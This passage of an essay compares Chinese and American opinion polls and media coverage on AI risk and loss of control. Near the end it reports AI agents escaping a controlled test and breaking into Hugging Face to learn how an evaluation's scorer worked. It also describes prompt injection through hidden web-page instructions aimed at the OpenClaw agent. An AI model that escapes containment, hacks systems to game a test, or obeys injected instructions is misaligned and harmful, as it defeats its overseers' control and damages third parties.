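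Yet 77% of all participants thought that people should develop strong AI. Participants could skip questions, but if everyone answered both of these, at least 45% believed that strong AI would pose an existential risk and that humanity should build it anyway. About 69% also thought that strong AI could live in harmony with humans. When Zeng and Sun asked participants to describe the risks in their own words, the most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. Participants who didn't work in AI were more convinced of the existential risk than those who did.

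The 68% in this survey is 51 points higher than the 17% in the student survey. That gap is larger than any between Chinese students and Americans in the table above, although both samples were Chinese and included many people who had studied science or technology. This must be partly because the 2021 question assumed that strong AI existed, whereas the students answered about AI in general, and half of them didn't say that it would ever surpass humans. Also, someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance of catastrophe can truthfully say that something "poses a risk". And people who volunteer for a long questionnaire on strong AI are probably more interested in its dangers than most. Neither number is a usable estimate of how many people in China fear extinction from AI.

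The best American counterpart to the 77% comes from a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the open letter. A majority of Americans thought that companies should never develop "expert-level" AI, or should develop it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Half thought that advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. This looks like the opposite of the Chinese result partly because the two polls again offered different answers. A Chinese participant who wanted strong AI only once it was safe could not choose that answer, and could easily have ended up among the 77%.

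In Zeng and Sun's survey, 89% of participants chose some date for the arrival of strong AI, from the earliest option up to and including "after 2120". Corvino and Li misread this total as showing that around 90% believed strong AI would appear only after 2120, which would have given Chinese respondents a strong reason not to worry. The most popular single answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun's own summary is confusingly worded, and they conclude from the total that Chinese scholars expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones, for whom they cite dates of 2109 and 2118. That conclusion is doubtful because a total that includes an answer with no end date can't be compared with a particular year.

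### A direct question, with a dozen answers

One study asked Chinese respondents explicitly about loss of control. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) had 60 people from China and 52 from Germany rate statements about what AI would do within ten years. They rated how likely, how risky, how beneficial and how good or bad overall each development was. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with zero as neutral. These are the results for the four statements closest to alignment.

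| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood, China | Likelihood, Germany | Risk, China | Risk, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −37.0 | 0.0 | +6.7 | +70.4 |
| considers humans as a threat | −22.9 | −40.7 | +6.2 | +40.7 |
| destroys humanity | −19.0 | −54.2 | +14.3 | −20.8 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +6.7 | +38.5 | +40.0 | +15.4 |

If their answers are taken at face value, the Chinese participants considered loss of control unlikely and not especially risky, while the Germans had no firm view of its likelihood but considered it very risky. But the Chinese considered AI that surpasses human intelligence riskier than the Germans did.

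These numbers are weak evidence. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, chosen at random, so on average about a dozen people from each country rated any one statement. The German participants' average rating apparently put AI destroying humanity on the less risky side of neutral. Perhaps some of them confused the event's risk with its likelihood, or a few odd answers moved the average. Brauner and colleagues advise caution about individual statements and base their conclusions on averages over all 71, which show the Chinese participants as more positive. They recruited through personal networks, and one Chinese graduate student passed the questionnaire on to friends, colleagues and relatives. The study also compares China with Germany rather than the United States, although Germans and Americans gave similar answers to Edelman's question about trust in AI. Here it mainly shows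 that researchers can ask Chinese respondents about AI destroying humanity in plain words.

Chinese polls on loss of control or superintelligence from 2025 or 2026 may exist, but none is easy to find. The available Chinese polls all predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems.

### American polls in September and October 2026

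Americans answered several polls shortly after those events, and after the heads of large AI companies had called for a slowdown. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes one by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September (margin of error 2.9 points). Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say "too fast".

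The two parties agreed about control. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Few people are likely to tell an interviewer that human control is unimportant, so some of this support reflects how easy the aim is to endorse. But respondents didn't endorse every attractive aim equally, since only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The question also measures what people want from the government, and a person can consider human control very important without expecting to lose it.

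A YouGov poll of 2,051 adults for CBS News, conducted from 16 to 18 September, came closer to measuring that expectation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is roughly the danger of misalignment that concerns alignment researchers. An even larger share worried about misuse, with people using the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

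In an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of respondents said there was a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. The share was 40% among Democrats and 24% among Republicans. More respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) and increasing inequality (54%). The poll also found that 62%, almost twice the share for extinction, saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This is close to the slow, "passive" loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe.

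YouGov's 44% in 2023 and Ipsos's 33% in 2026 are not directly comparable, so the lower figure does not show that fear of extinction has declined. YouGov's figure includes people who called extinction "somewhat likely", while Ipsos's includes only those who saw a "high risk". Counting only the 17% who told YouGov that extinction was "very likely" would make fear seem to have nearly doubled.

There is some evidence that loss of control is not Americans' main worry about AI. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, an article by a pollster for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that voters who had to choose between two worries leaned towards AI disrupting the economy over AI falling out of human control. This is compatible with the AP-NORC result, in which workers and human control received nearly equal support, but the forced choice makes it clearer that many people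 who want human control are thinking about their jobs first.

American concern was also high before the incidents of 2026. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), nearly the same share as in AP-NORC's poll seven months later. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a sudden change. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only slightly, from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March.

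Polls differ on whether worry about AI has grown over a longer period. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points from two years earlier. But the Foundation for American Innovation's pollster found that the share who said AI made them feel worried had fallen over three years, to around four in ten. Fox News asked voters to rate their worry on a scale, while the Foundation's pollster used a list of feelings, and it isn't obvious which describes the trend better.

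None of these American figures is directly comparable with the student survey. The 33% of Americans who saw a high risk of extinction were from a national sample in October 2026, while the 17% of students who saw a threat attended two elite universities and answered a different question in April 2024. The 2023 polls were closer in wording to the student survey, but they were conducted a year earlier and also sampled adults of all ages.

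Age probably doesn't explain why the students look calm. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, and in the ABC poll 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. If young Americans were also more worried than older ones in 2023, comparing the students with Americans their own age would have shown a larger gap. The effect of attending an elite university is harder to guess. It is also unknown whether Chinese students would give the same answers after two and a half more years of progress in AI.

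### Safety or staying ahead

Americans want slower development, but they also want their country to be ahead of China. Most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive, and that it had to do so faster than China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) draws on a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI and another 34% said it was somewhat important. More respondents thought China was ahead in developing AI (36%) than thought the United States was (12%), and a third weren't sure.

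When polls ask Americans to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, large majorities choose safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% said it was more important to ensure that AI is developed "safely and responsibly", and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*). The margin was wider in a Fox poll that named China as a rival. Eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China".

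Both questions make safety sound as if it has no downside, because neither mentions that being careful might mean losing the lead. The same Reuters/Ipsos respondents were less sure about slowing down, with 55% saying it would be a good thing, 13% saying it would be a bad thing, and the rest not knowing or not answering. Support was 18 points lower for slowing down than for being responsible, though most of the difference was indecision rather than opposition.

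In the Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership in AI highly important, as did 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. Republicans were also less likely to say that AI was developing too fast, so for some Americans, wanting the country to lead does go with less concern about the pace of development.

There is no comparable Chinese question about choosing between safety and beating the United States. Asked whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries, 61% of the students disagreed and 26% agreed. Corvino and Li found nothing equivalent in American polls, and the American results they cite are mixed. In 2023, 59% of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, but 71% of American adults disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance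 chips to China.

Chinese opinion also mixes rivalry and cooperation. In the *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, a public opinion survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, respondents supported economic cooperation with the United States even though they believed it was trying to contain China's development. Someone with both views might want an agreement on AI safety but suspect that an American proposal to slow down was meant to keep China behind.

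## How far survey answers from China can be trusted, and what they mean

Skewed samples, fear of the authorities and awkward wording could each make the Chinese public look more optimistic about AI than it is. All three probably have some effect, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap with the United States, which is at least 34 points on the main questions about benefits and trust. Most Chinese optimism seems sincere. It is less clear what respondents mean by it, and some of their apparent enthusiasm may be fear of missing out.

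### Who answers online polls

Pollsters who compare many countries mostly reach Chinese respondents through online panels. The Melbourne researchers surveyed at least 1,000 people in each country and call their samples nationally representative because they match the adult population by gender, age and region. Edelman matched its samples the same way. But these quotas don't distinguish a retired teacher who has joined a survey panel from a farmer of the same gender, age and region who is rarely online, and only the teacher is likely to take part. So Stanford HAI's warning about urban, educated samples applies even when the quotas are met.

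Online panels in China over-represent people who are younger, university-educated or better paid, which should push up the Chinese figures for trust in AI. KPMG reports that these groups trust AI more across the 47 countries in the Melbourne study. American panels have the same bias, but it probably matters less because fewer Americans are hard to reach online.

A rough calculation suggests that the adults missing from the panels could narrow the gap between China and the United States but not close it. Suppose the panels miss half of all Chinese adults, and 69% of the other half think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, as the Melbourne survey found. The national figure would fall to the American 35% only if 1% of the missing half agreed. Ipsos's figure of about 85% would fall to 45% only if 5% of them did. Neither is believable. If agreement among the missing half were 20 points lower than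 among respondents, already a large difference, the Melbourne figure would fall to 59% and the gap would narrow from 34 points to 24.

Comparing China with other emerging economies removes some of the sampling problem, because their online panels have similar weaknesses. KPMG found that 68% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Sampling doesn't explain the 11-point gap between China and the emerging-economy average unless Chinese panels are much more skewed than the others.

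### Whether people say what they think

Some respondents may also misstate their opinions because their real ones seem unsafe or unwelcome, which is known as preference falsification. Corvino and Li acknowledge that they could do little to control for it in their survey of Beijing students. The answers were anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, and a cautious student might have wondered who else would see them.

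Political scientists estimate falsification with list experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 200 people support the government. She splits them at random into two equal groups. People in the first group read three harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", and report only how many they agree with. Their average is 1.5. The second group does the same with those three statements plus "I support the government", and its average is 2.2.

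Because the researcher assigned people to the two groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 0.7 must come from the added statement, so about 70% of the second group support the government. If 90% say they do when she asks them directly, she estimates falsification at 20 percentage points.

The method works because someone who answers "two" hasn't revealed which two statements they agree with. A critic of the government who also disagrees with all the harmless statements would have to answer "none" and so reveal their view, so researchers try to choose harmless statements such that almost everyone agrees with at least one. Small samples give imprecise results because one group may happen to contain more people who like spicy food. A respondent who doesn't trust the researchers at all may also add one to their answer to be safe, which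 would make the experiment underestimate falsification.

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) used four list experiments in an online survey in China. On all four measures, support for the regime was 16 to 22 percentage points higher when people were asked directly than in the list experiment. Estimates of this gap from other surveys vary widely. It was 4 points for trust in the central government in face-to-face interviews in 2012–13, but averaged more than 25 points in online surveys in 2020. Even by the highest estimates of the gap, about half of respondents support the political system.

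Nobody has measured how much Chinese respondents falsify their answers about AI, so the following table is only an illustration. It shows how much of two gaps between China and the United States would remain if Chinese respondents overstated their approval of AI as much as they overstate their political support, and Americans answered frankly.

| Assumed overstatement in China | What remains of a gap of 85% to 45% | What remains of a gap of 69% to 35% |
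|---|---|---|
| None | 40 points | 34 points |
| 16 points | 24 points | 18 points |
| 22 points | 18 points | 12 points |
| 28 points | 12 points | 6 points |

Falsification alone would not close either gap, but together with the sampling problem it could nearly close the Melbourne one. If the true Melbourne figure for panel members were 22 points lower, and people outside the panels were another 20 points less favourable, the gap would shrink to 2 points.

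Chinese respondents probably misreport their views on AI much less than their views on politics, because criticising a chatbot is safer than criticising Xi Jinping. They do criticise AI in surveys. When pollsters ask directly, around nine in ten typically say that they trust or support the central government, but in the Melbourne survey 31% did not say that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and most said they were concerned about negative outcomes.

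In the example of the 200 people, 30% did not support the government, and two thirds of them hid it. If two thirds of the Chinese people with reservations about AI had also hidden them from the Melbourne researchers, the 31% who expressed reservations would be only a third of those who had them, and the true figure would be 93%. That would make China far more hostile to AI than the United States, which seems implausible, so fear of giving the wrong answer must be weaker on AI than on support for the government.

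A question's sensitivity also depends on whether the government has a known position on it. Corvino and Li say that two of their questions, on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States, had political implications. Most students gave the answer the government would prefer on both, so these results are less reliable than their answers about whether AI would become more intelligent than humans, which had no obvious official line. The bias can also change direction. Since Xi's speech in July 2026, worry about losing control of AI has had official backing, so respondents to a new poll might exaggerate their concern.

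Robinson and Tannenberg found that self-censorship was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Online panels overrepresent young people and city dwellers, so they may also overrepresent people who censor themselves, although researchers disagree about which groups do this most. For little more than the cost of an ordinary poll, a pollster could measure how much each group censors itself about AI by adding a statement such as "I worry that humans will lose control of AI" to a list experiment and asking a separate sample directly whether they agree with it.

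### Translation and the habit of agreeing

Even frank answers can mislead if the question changes in translation. Corvino and Li could not literally translate "transformative AI", which usually refers to future systems that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They instead used the Chinese for "frontier AI", which they considered close in meaning, and framed the questions so that people would probably give the same answers in either language. But frontier AI already exists, and someone could be calm about it and still fear future systems. Giving bilingual students one version or the other at random would show whether the wording matters.

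"Trust" is vague even without translation, and Asterisk suggests it could also mean believing that AI will bring opportunities too good to miss. Ipsos (2026) found that 79% of Chinese respondents did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific countries it compared. This is compatible with the 87% who told Edelman that they trusted AI, since people can trust a tool in general and still doubt some of its answers. But it makes the 87% weaker evidence of confidence that AI is safe.

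Chinese optimism about AI does not seem to come from the habit of agreeing with whatever statement a pollster presents, which is stronger in some countries than in others. If it did, Chinese respondents would agree with alarming statements as readily as with hopeful ones. Most of the Beijing students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, but few agreed that it could threaten the human race, and most rejected the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

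The larger polls also suggest that a general habit of agreeing does not explain the Chinese answers, since it would have raised the figures for both excitement and nervousness. According to Ipsos, 79% of Indians said AI made them excited and 63% said it made them nervous, and the figures for Thailand were 77% and 61%. Those respondents may have agreed with both statements out of habit, or they may have felt both. In China 83% were excited, but Ipsos describes Indians and Thais as much more nervous than the Chinese.

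### Growth, official encouragement and useful products

If most of the answers are sincere, the simplest explanation for the optimism is that living standards in China have risen alongside new technology for decades. According to Asterisk, China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025, and people who had never held a bank card went straight from cash to paying by phone. Someone who has lived through this has good reason to expect the next technology to help as well.

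If this explanation is right, people in other fast-growing countries should also be optimistic, and they are. KPMG reports that 84% of people in emerging economies accept the use of AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. Corvino and Li consider their students' optimism closer to opinion in the Global South than in Europe or America. South Korea, where 74% of respondents told Ipsos that AI excited them, looks like an exception because it is already rich, but it also grew quickly within living memory.

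The explanation also implies that older Chinese people, who remember being poorer, should be at least as optimistic as the young. In Edelman's survey, they trusted AI nearly as much as young Chinese people did, while older Americans trusted it much less than young Americans did. The gap in trust between the countries was therefore 48 points among the young and 63 points among older people. This is consistent with people learning optimism from experience, but also with older Chinese people being more guarded with pollsters. Growth doesn't explain why people in China are so much less nervous than people in India and Thailand, whose economies have also grown.

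Official encouragement might explain that difference. Chinese schools teach that the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution and that foreign powers defeated and humiliated the country as a result. Asterisk quotes a 2019 warning in a state newspaper that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye." If such messages shape opinion, people who follow state media closely should be more optimistic than people of the same age and income who don't, and opinion should move when the message changes. Xi's speech on loss of control is an unusually good chance to test this, because a poll that repeated the students' questions now would show whether concern has risen since the leadership began to express it.

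The evidence so far is mixed. People in India and Thailand are excited about AI too, so a public can be enthusiastic without encouragement from a ruling Communist Party. Chinese people also don't always do as officials suggest. Asterisk reports that state media remade a popular 1999 song as "New Bot" in January 2026 to promote AI and robotics, but it did not become a hit. And despite repeated government warnings about security risks, thousands of people queued to install OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on a user's own device. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that Chinese enthusiasm for AI is not only obedience to the government.

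Trust in the government may do more than government slogans to explain optimism about AI. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% across countries, and both publics are also among the most optimistic about AI. To test whether trust in the state also explains Chinese optimism, a pollster would have to ask the same Chinese respondents about both AI and the government, and falsification is worst in answers about the government.

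Another possible cause is experience with useful products, since people who use a tool every day and find it helpful are likely to think well of it. KPMG found that 93% of Chinese employees intentionally used AI at work, while the worldwide figure for regular use was 58%. Asterisk cites somewhat different figures from a KPMG study, 88% for China and 48% for the United States. But liking AI could also make people more willing to try it, and some employees use it because their managers expect them to. Surveying the same people before and after their employer introduces AI would separate these possibilities better than a single poll can.

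People learn little from using AI every day about the dangers that concern alignment researchers. KPMG found that people worldwide were more confident in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effects on society. A user whose model drafts good emails has evidence of its technical ability, but very little about whether anyone could control a far more capable system.

### The last bus

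Asterisk's essay argues that Chinese people welcome AI because they are afraid of what happens to those who don't. Its evidence comes mostly from the 1990s, when the government exposed state enterprises to market competition under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency" and let many shrink or collapse. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999.

The north-east suffered most. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the city of Shenyang, about half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. They also lost the housing, medical care, pensions and children's schools that their *danwei*, or work unit, had provided. The government set up re-employment centres and living allowances, but there was too little money and some of it never arrived. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, near Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and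 2001. Because some people were getting rich while others lost everything, many concluded that those who lost out had been lazy or too slow to adapt.

The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that if you miss the current opportunity, you will miss everything. On this account, the last bus was learning English around 2000 and learning to code in the late 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. Someone with this attitude could sincerely tell a pollster that AI is beneficial, and mean that they can't risk ignoring it. They might also think that AI is good for the country but bad for them, which is how many people now see the layoffs.

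Some poll results fit this argument well. Asterisk cites a survey in which 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% held both views. In Ipsos polling, 79% said they use AI tools without always trusting them, which the argument would also predict.

The argument that fear of being left behind drives Chinese excitement about AI has problems as an explanation of the gap with America. The fear is not especially Chinese, since KPMG found that half of employees worldwide feel they will be left behind if they don't use AI. India and Thailand are about as excited as China but have not had its layoffs. If Chinese excitement were mostly disguised fear, some of that fear should show up when pollsters ask about nervousness, yet Chinese respondents report less nervousness than Indians or Thais do.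 In Edelman's survey, they were also much less likely than Americans to expect generative AI to leave people like them behind. A defender could reply that people who have already adopted AI no longer expect to be left behind, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the argument.

A regional comparison would be a better test. If memories of the layoffs drive enthusiasm for AI, people over 45 in the north-east should be just as eager to adopt it as people in the Pearl River Delta, but more afraid of it. If good experiences of growth drive enthusiasm, people in the north-east should be less enthusiastic. Edelman and the Melbourne researchers set quotas by region, so they may have some of the data. But the north-east had only 7.9% of China's population in 2016, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 80 people from there, too few to divide by age, and a pollster would have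 to recruit extra respondents in the region.

Asterisk observes that Americans who want to pause or stop AI development believe somebody can still steer it, whereas Chinese workers in the 1990s could not steer the changes they faced. That may be why so many respondents in Zeng Yi's 2023 survey doubted that a pause would work. Low support for a pause is therefore weaker evidence of low concern in China than it would be in the United States.

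## How Chinese and American media report the danger

News coverage could explain part of the gap in opinion if Americans mostly read warnings about AI and Chinese people mostly read about its benefits. English-language newspapers in the two countries differ in this way. But researchers have mostly measured caution, tone and broad types of harm, and no study seems to compare how often Chinese and American media discuss losing control of AI. Chinese media sometimes spread alarm, as they did over the AI agent OpenClaw in spring 2026, but Chinese people who share that alarm have far fewer ways than Americans to organise in response.

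### Newspapers in English

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) applied one coding scheme to Chinese and American newspapers. They collected 8,924 articles mainly about AI from twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that matched a search for AI but were mainly about something else.

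The researchers used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sum up the moral of each article in a sentence and reduce that moral to a few keywords. An article about a hospital whose software missed tumours might yield the moral "test a tool before you trust it" and the keywords "caution" and "responsibility". The researchers classed keywords such as "caution", "responsibility", "risk" and "privacy" as cautionary, and treated words such as "progress" and "efficiency" as signs of a story about innovation. They also used the models to rate each article as positive, neutral or negative.

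North American articles were more often cautionary and more often negative. The table shows the estimated share of negative articles. Piper and Pearman give only a range for the other regions, so the figures for China come from their regression coefficients.

| | North American papers | Chinese papers |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 33.1% | 12.8% |
| Other articles | 40.8% | 24.5% |

Piper and Pearman conclude that the caution about AI in North American papers mostly reflects a general habit of negative reporting. North American papers were also more negative in the other articles. When the researchers adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

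This conclusion is less convincing for China than for the other regions. Chinese newspapers were about half as negative in articles about AI as in other articles, while North American newspapers were about four fifths as negative. The Chinese newspapers therefore seem to have treated AI unusually gently. After adjusting for tone, the odds that a Chinese article had a cautionary moral were still about 35% lower than for a North American one, whereas the difference between North America and the Middle East almost disappeared.

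The adjustment is also questionable. An article that warns about AI is likely to be negative because of the warning, so comparing articles with the same tone removes some of the difference that the researchers wanted to explain. The prompts in the paper's appendix are about how the article represents AI, which is an odd question for articles on other subjects, so the second row of the table may not measure general negativity very well.

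A bigger problem for comparing the two countries is that the Chinese articles came from only two newspapers, the Hong Kong-based South China Morning Post and the state-run China Daily. Few people in mainland China get their news from either, so these results can't explain Chinese public opinion. An earlier comparison, *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022), has the same weakness. It found that the Washington Post was more critical of AI than the South China Morning Post, which presented the technology as a driver of economic growth and global influence.

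### How often loss of control comes up

An article's moral can be cautionary without concerning alignment. An article about AI companies using novels without permission would count as cautionary, as would one about an AI system escaping human control. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) came closer to measuring coverage of alignment. It used GPT-4o to classify the harms mentioned in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Its "existential risks" category includes loss of control and misalignment as well as human extinction.

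Among the 16,312 articles that reported any harm from AI, 7.2% mentioned an existential risk (6.7% in North America). About half of the articles mentioned societal risks, such as job losses or deception in politics. Only 38% of the full sample reported a harm, so existential risks appeared in slightly under 3% of all articles. Paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from retrieving most of the articles they found, so their sample probably under-represents subscription newspapers. They report results by region, so there is no Chinese figure to compare with North America's.

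*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers six countries but not China, found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%. This is surprising because American Democrats are more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction from AI. Within the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets also emphasised different risks, so the average for the American press may hide large differences in what individual Americans read.

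Coverage of national competition is also hard to compare between the two countries. CSET's *Contending Frames* searched 7.9 million articles published by American sources between 2012 and 2020 for several framings of AI, including competition and "Killer Robots". No study has run the same searches on Chinese media. But Nguyen and Hekman's finding about global influence suggests that rivalry is not only an American theme.

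The most useful evidence from Chinese-language sources predates ChatGPT. In *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) searched for posts about "AI ethics" and "AI morality" up to the end of 2020. They hand-coded 395 articles from public accounts on WeChat and 372 answers on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with technology workers and students.

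| What the post said about AI's effects | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Both good and bad, or neutral | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| Mainly benefits | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| No assessment | 28.1% | 6.5% |

People who write about ethics are more likely than others to discuss risks, so these figures probably overstate the worry in Chinese writing about AI generally. Earlier research that Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite found that social media mostly followed official media in emphasising AI's economic benefits, with little critical debate. Still, the figures show that Chinese internet users could discuss AI's risks and many did.

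The researchers classed about a tenth of the concerns on each platform as "concerns for humanity". Some of these were about machines surpassing and threatening people, but others were about isolation or the loss of human warmth in care and teaching. Some Zhihu users also feared that a self-conscious AI would manipulate people, which the researchers put in a separate category, human autonomy. So the data don't show how many posts were about loss of control.

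Many of the worries on both platforms came from abroad, and the fear of AI taking over often came from the United States. About 59% of the WeChat articles cited at least one American source, and most of their examples of biased algorithms were foreign, such as an Amazon recruiting system that favoured men. On Zhihu, users who feared for humanity often referred to films such as *The Matrix*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

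In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models in a controlled environment. Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) reports that, to satisfy its testing goal, an agent powered by the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and suspected that an AI agent had acted on its own. OpenAI announced on 21 July that two of its models were responsible.

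The incident resembles reward hacking, except that the agent attacked another company instead of only spoiling its developers' own work. It was also a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but not in the stricter sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI contained its agents afterwards.

Early English-language reports mostly presented the incident as machines disobeying. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), in the business magazine Fortune, reported that the models had hacked into Hugging Face "in order to cheat on an evaluation". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later gave a slightly different account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluding that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

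Reuters wrote that the agent "went rogue", and so did the German broadcaster DW in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). This wording puts the blame on the model, although OpenAI had designed both the test and the containment that failed. Some reports left more room to blame the company. Reuters added that flaws could surprise even top developers. The word "blamed" in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* invites readers to ask whether OpenAI should have blamed itself, and the article described a debate about stronger guardrails and how far agents can act on their own.

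None of these reports treated the danger mainly as a matter of competition with China. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discussed China as a source of help. It said that an American model had attacked an American company and that a Chinese open-source model had provided a way to defend against the attack.

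Chinese state media had little reason to play down a story in which an American company failed and a Chinese model was useful. Their explanation of the story, in outlets such as Xinhua, the People's Daily and the Global Times, matters more. An article about OpenAI's carelessness would teach readers something different from one saying that any laboratory, including a Chinese one, could lose control of its agents. No one seems to have compared this coverage systematically yet.

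Coverage of the September calls by American AI leaders for slower development would be even more revealing, but it is equally hard to compare. Chinese commentators could have treated the calls as sincere or as a way of holding China back. Those who suspected the calls might still have worried about losing control of AI, so counting articles that expressed suspicion would measure distrust of America at least as much as worry about AI. A better measure would be the number of articles in which commentators said whether the danger itself was real.

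### The lobster manual

Chinese alarm about OpenClaw, the agent that thousands of people in China queued to install, is better documented. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how the warnings spread. On 5 February 2026 the industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, issued a broader warning. A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence and counter-espionage agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title seems to be a joke about the claw in OpenClaw's name.

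CNCERT warned of malicious plugins, known vulnerabilities, misinterpretation of what the user wants, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page. For example, a user might ask OpenClaw to summarise a page that contains an invisible instruction to send the user's private files to a stranger. OpenClaw can read the instruction and may follow it. The Ministry of State Security added that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation.

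Only one of these risks, misinterpretation of what the user wants, is clearly misalignment. An agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder has done something its user didn't intend, with no attacker involved. Prompt injection also makes an agent act against its user's interests, but an attacker causes it. None of these warnings was about people being unable to stop the agent. The draft guide from TC260, the standards committee, included instructions on uninstalling OpenClaw, which make sense only if the user remains in control.

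Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, came closer to the concerns of alignment researchers. He said a good agent should be "an honest risk communicator" rather than a flashy program that can do everything. An agent that honestly reports what might go wrong is easier to supervise, whether the problem comes from an attacker or the agent itself.

The warnings reached well beyond cybersecurity specialists. The phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on Xiaohongshu, a social network also called RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. A million views is less than one for every thousand people in China, and the joke in the title probably attracted some people who weren't worried. But the episode shows that Chinese security agencies and the Party's main newspaper are willing to publicise the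 dangers of a popular AI product.

State media also carried warnings about more extreme dangers that spring. In an article on AI law, scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law argued that as AI becomes more capable, its risks shift from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". They included loss of control among the extreme risks and called for safety standards and emergency procedures. According to AI Safety in China, state media reshared the article widely. Loss of control was therefore an acceptable subject in official media before Xi Jinping spoke about it in July.

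### The missing opposition

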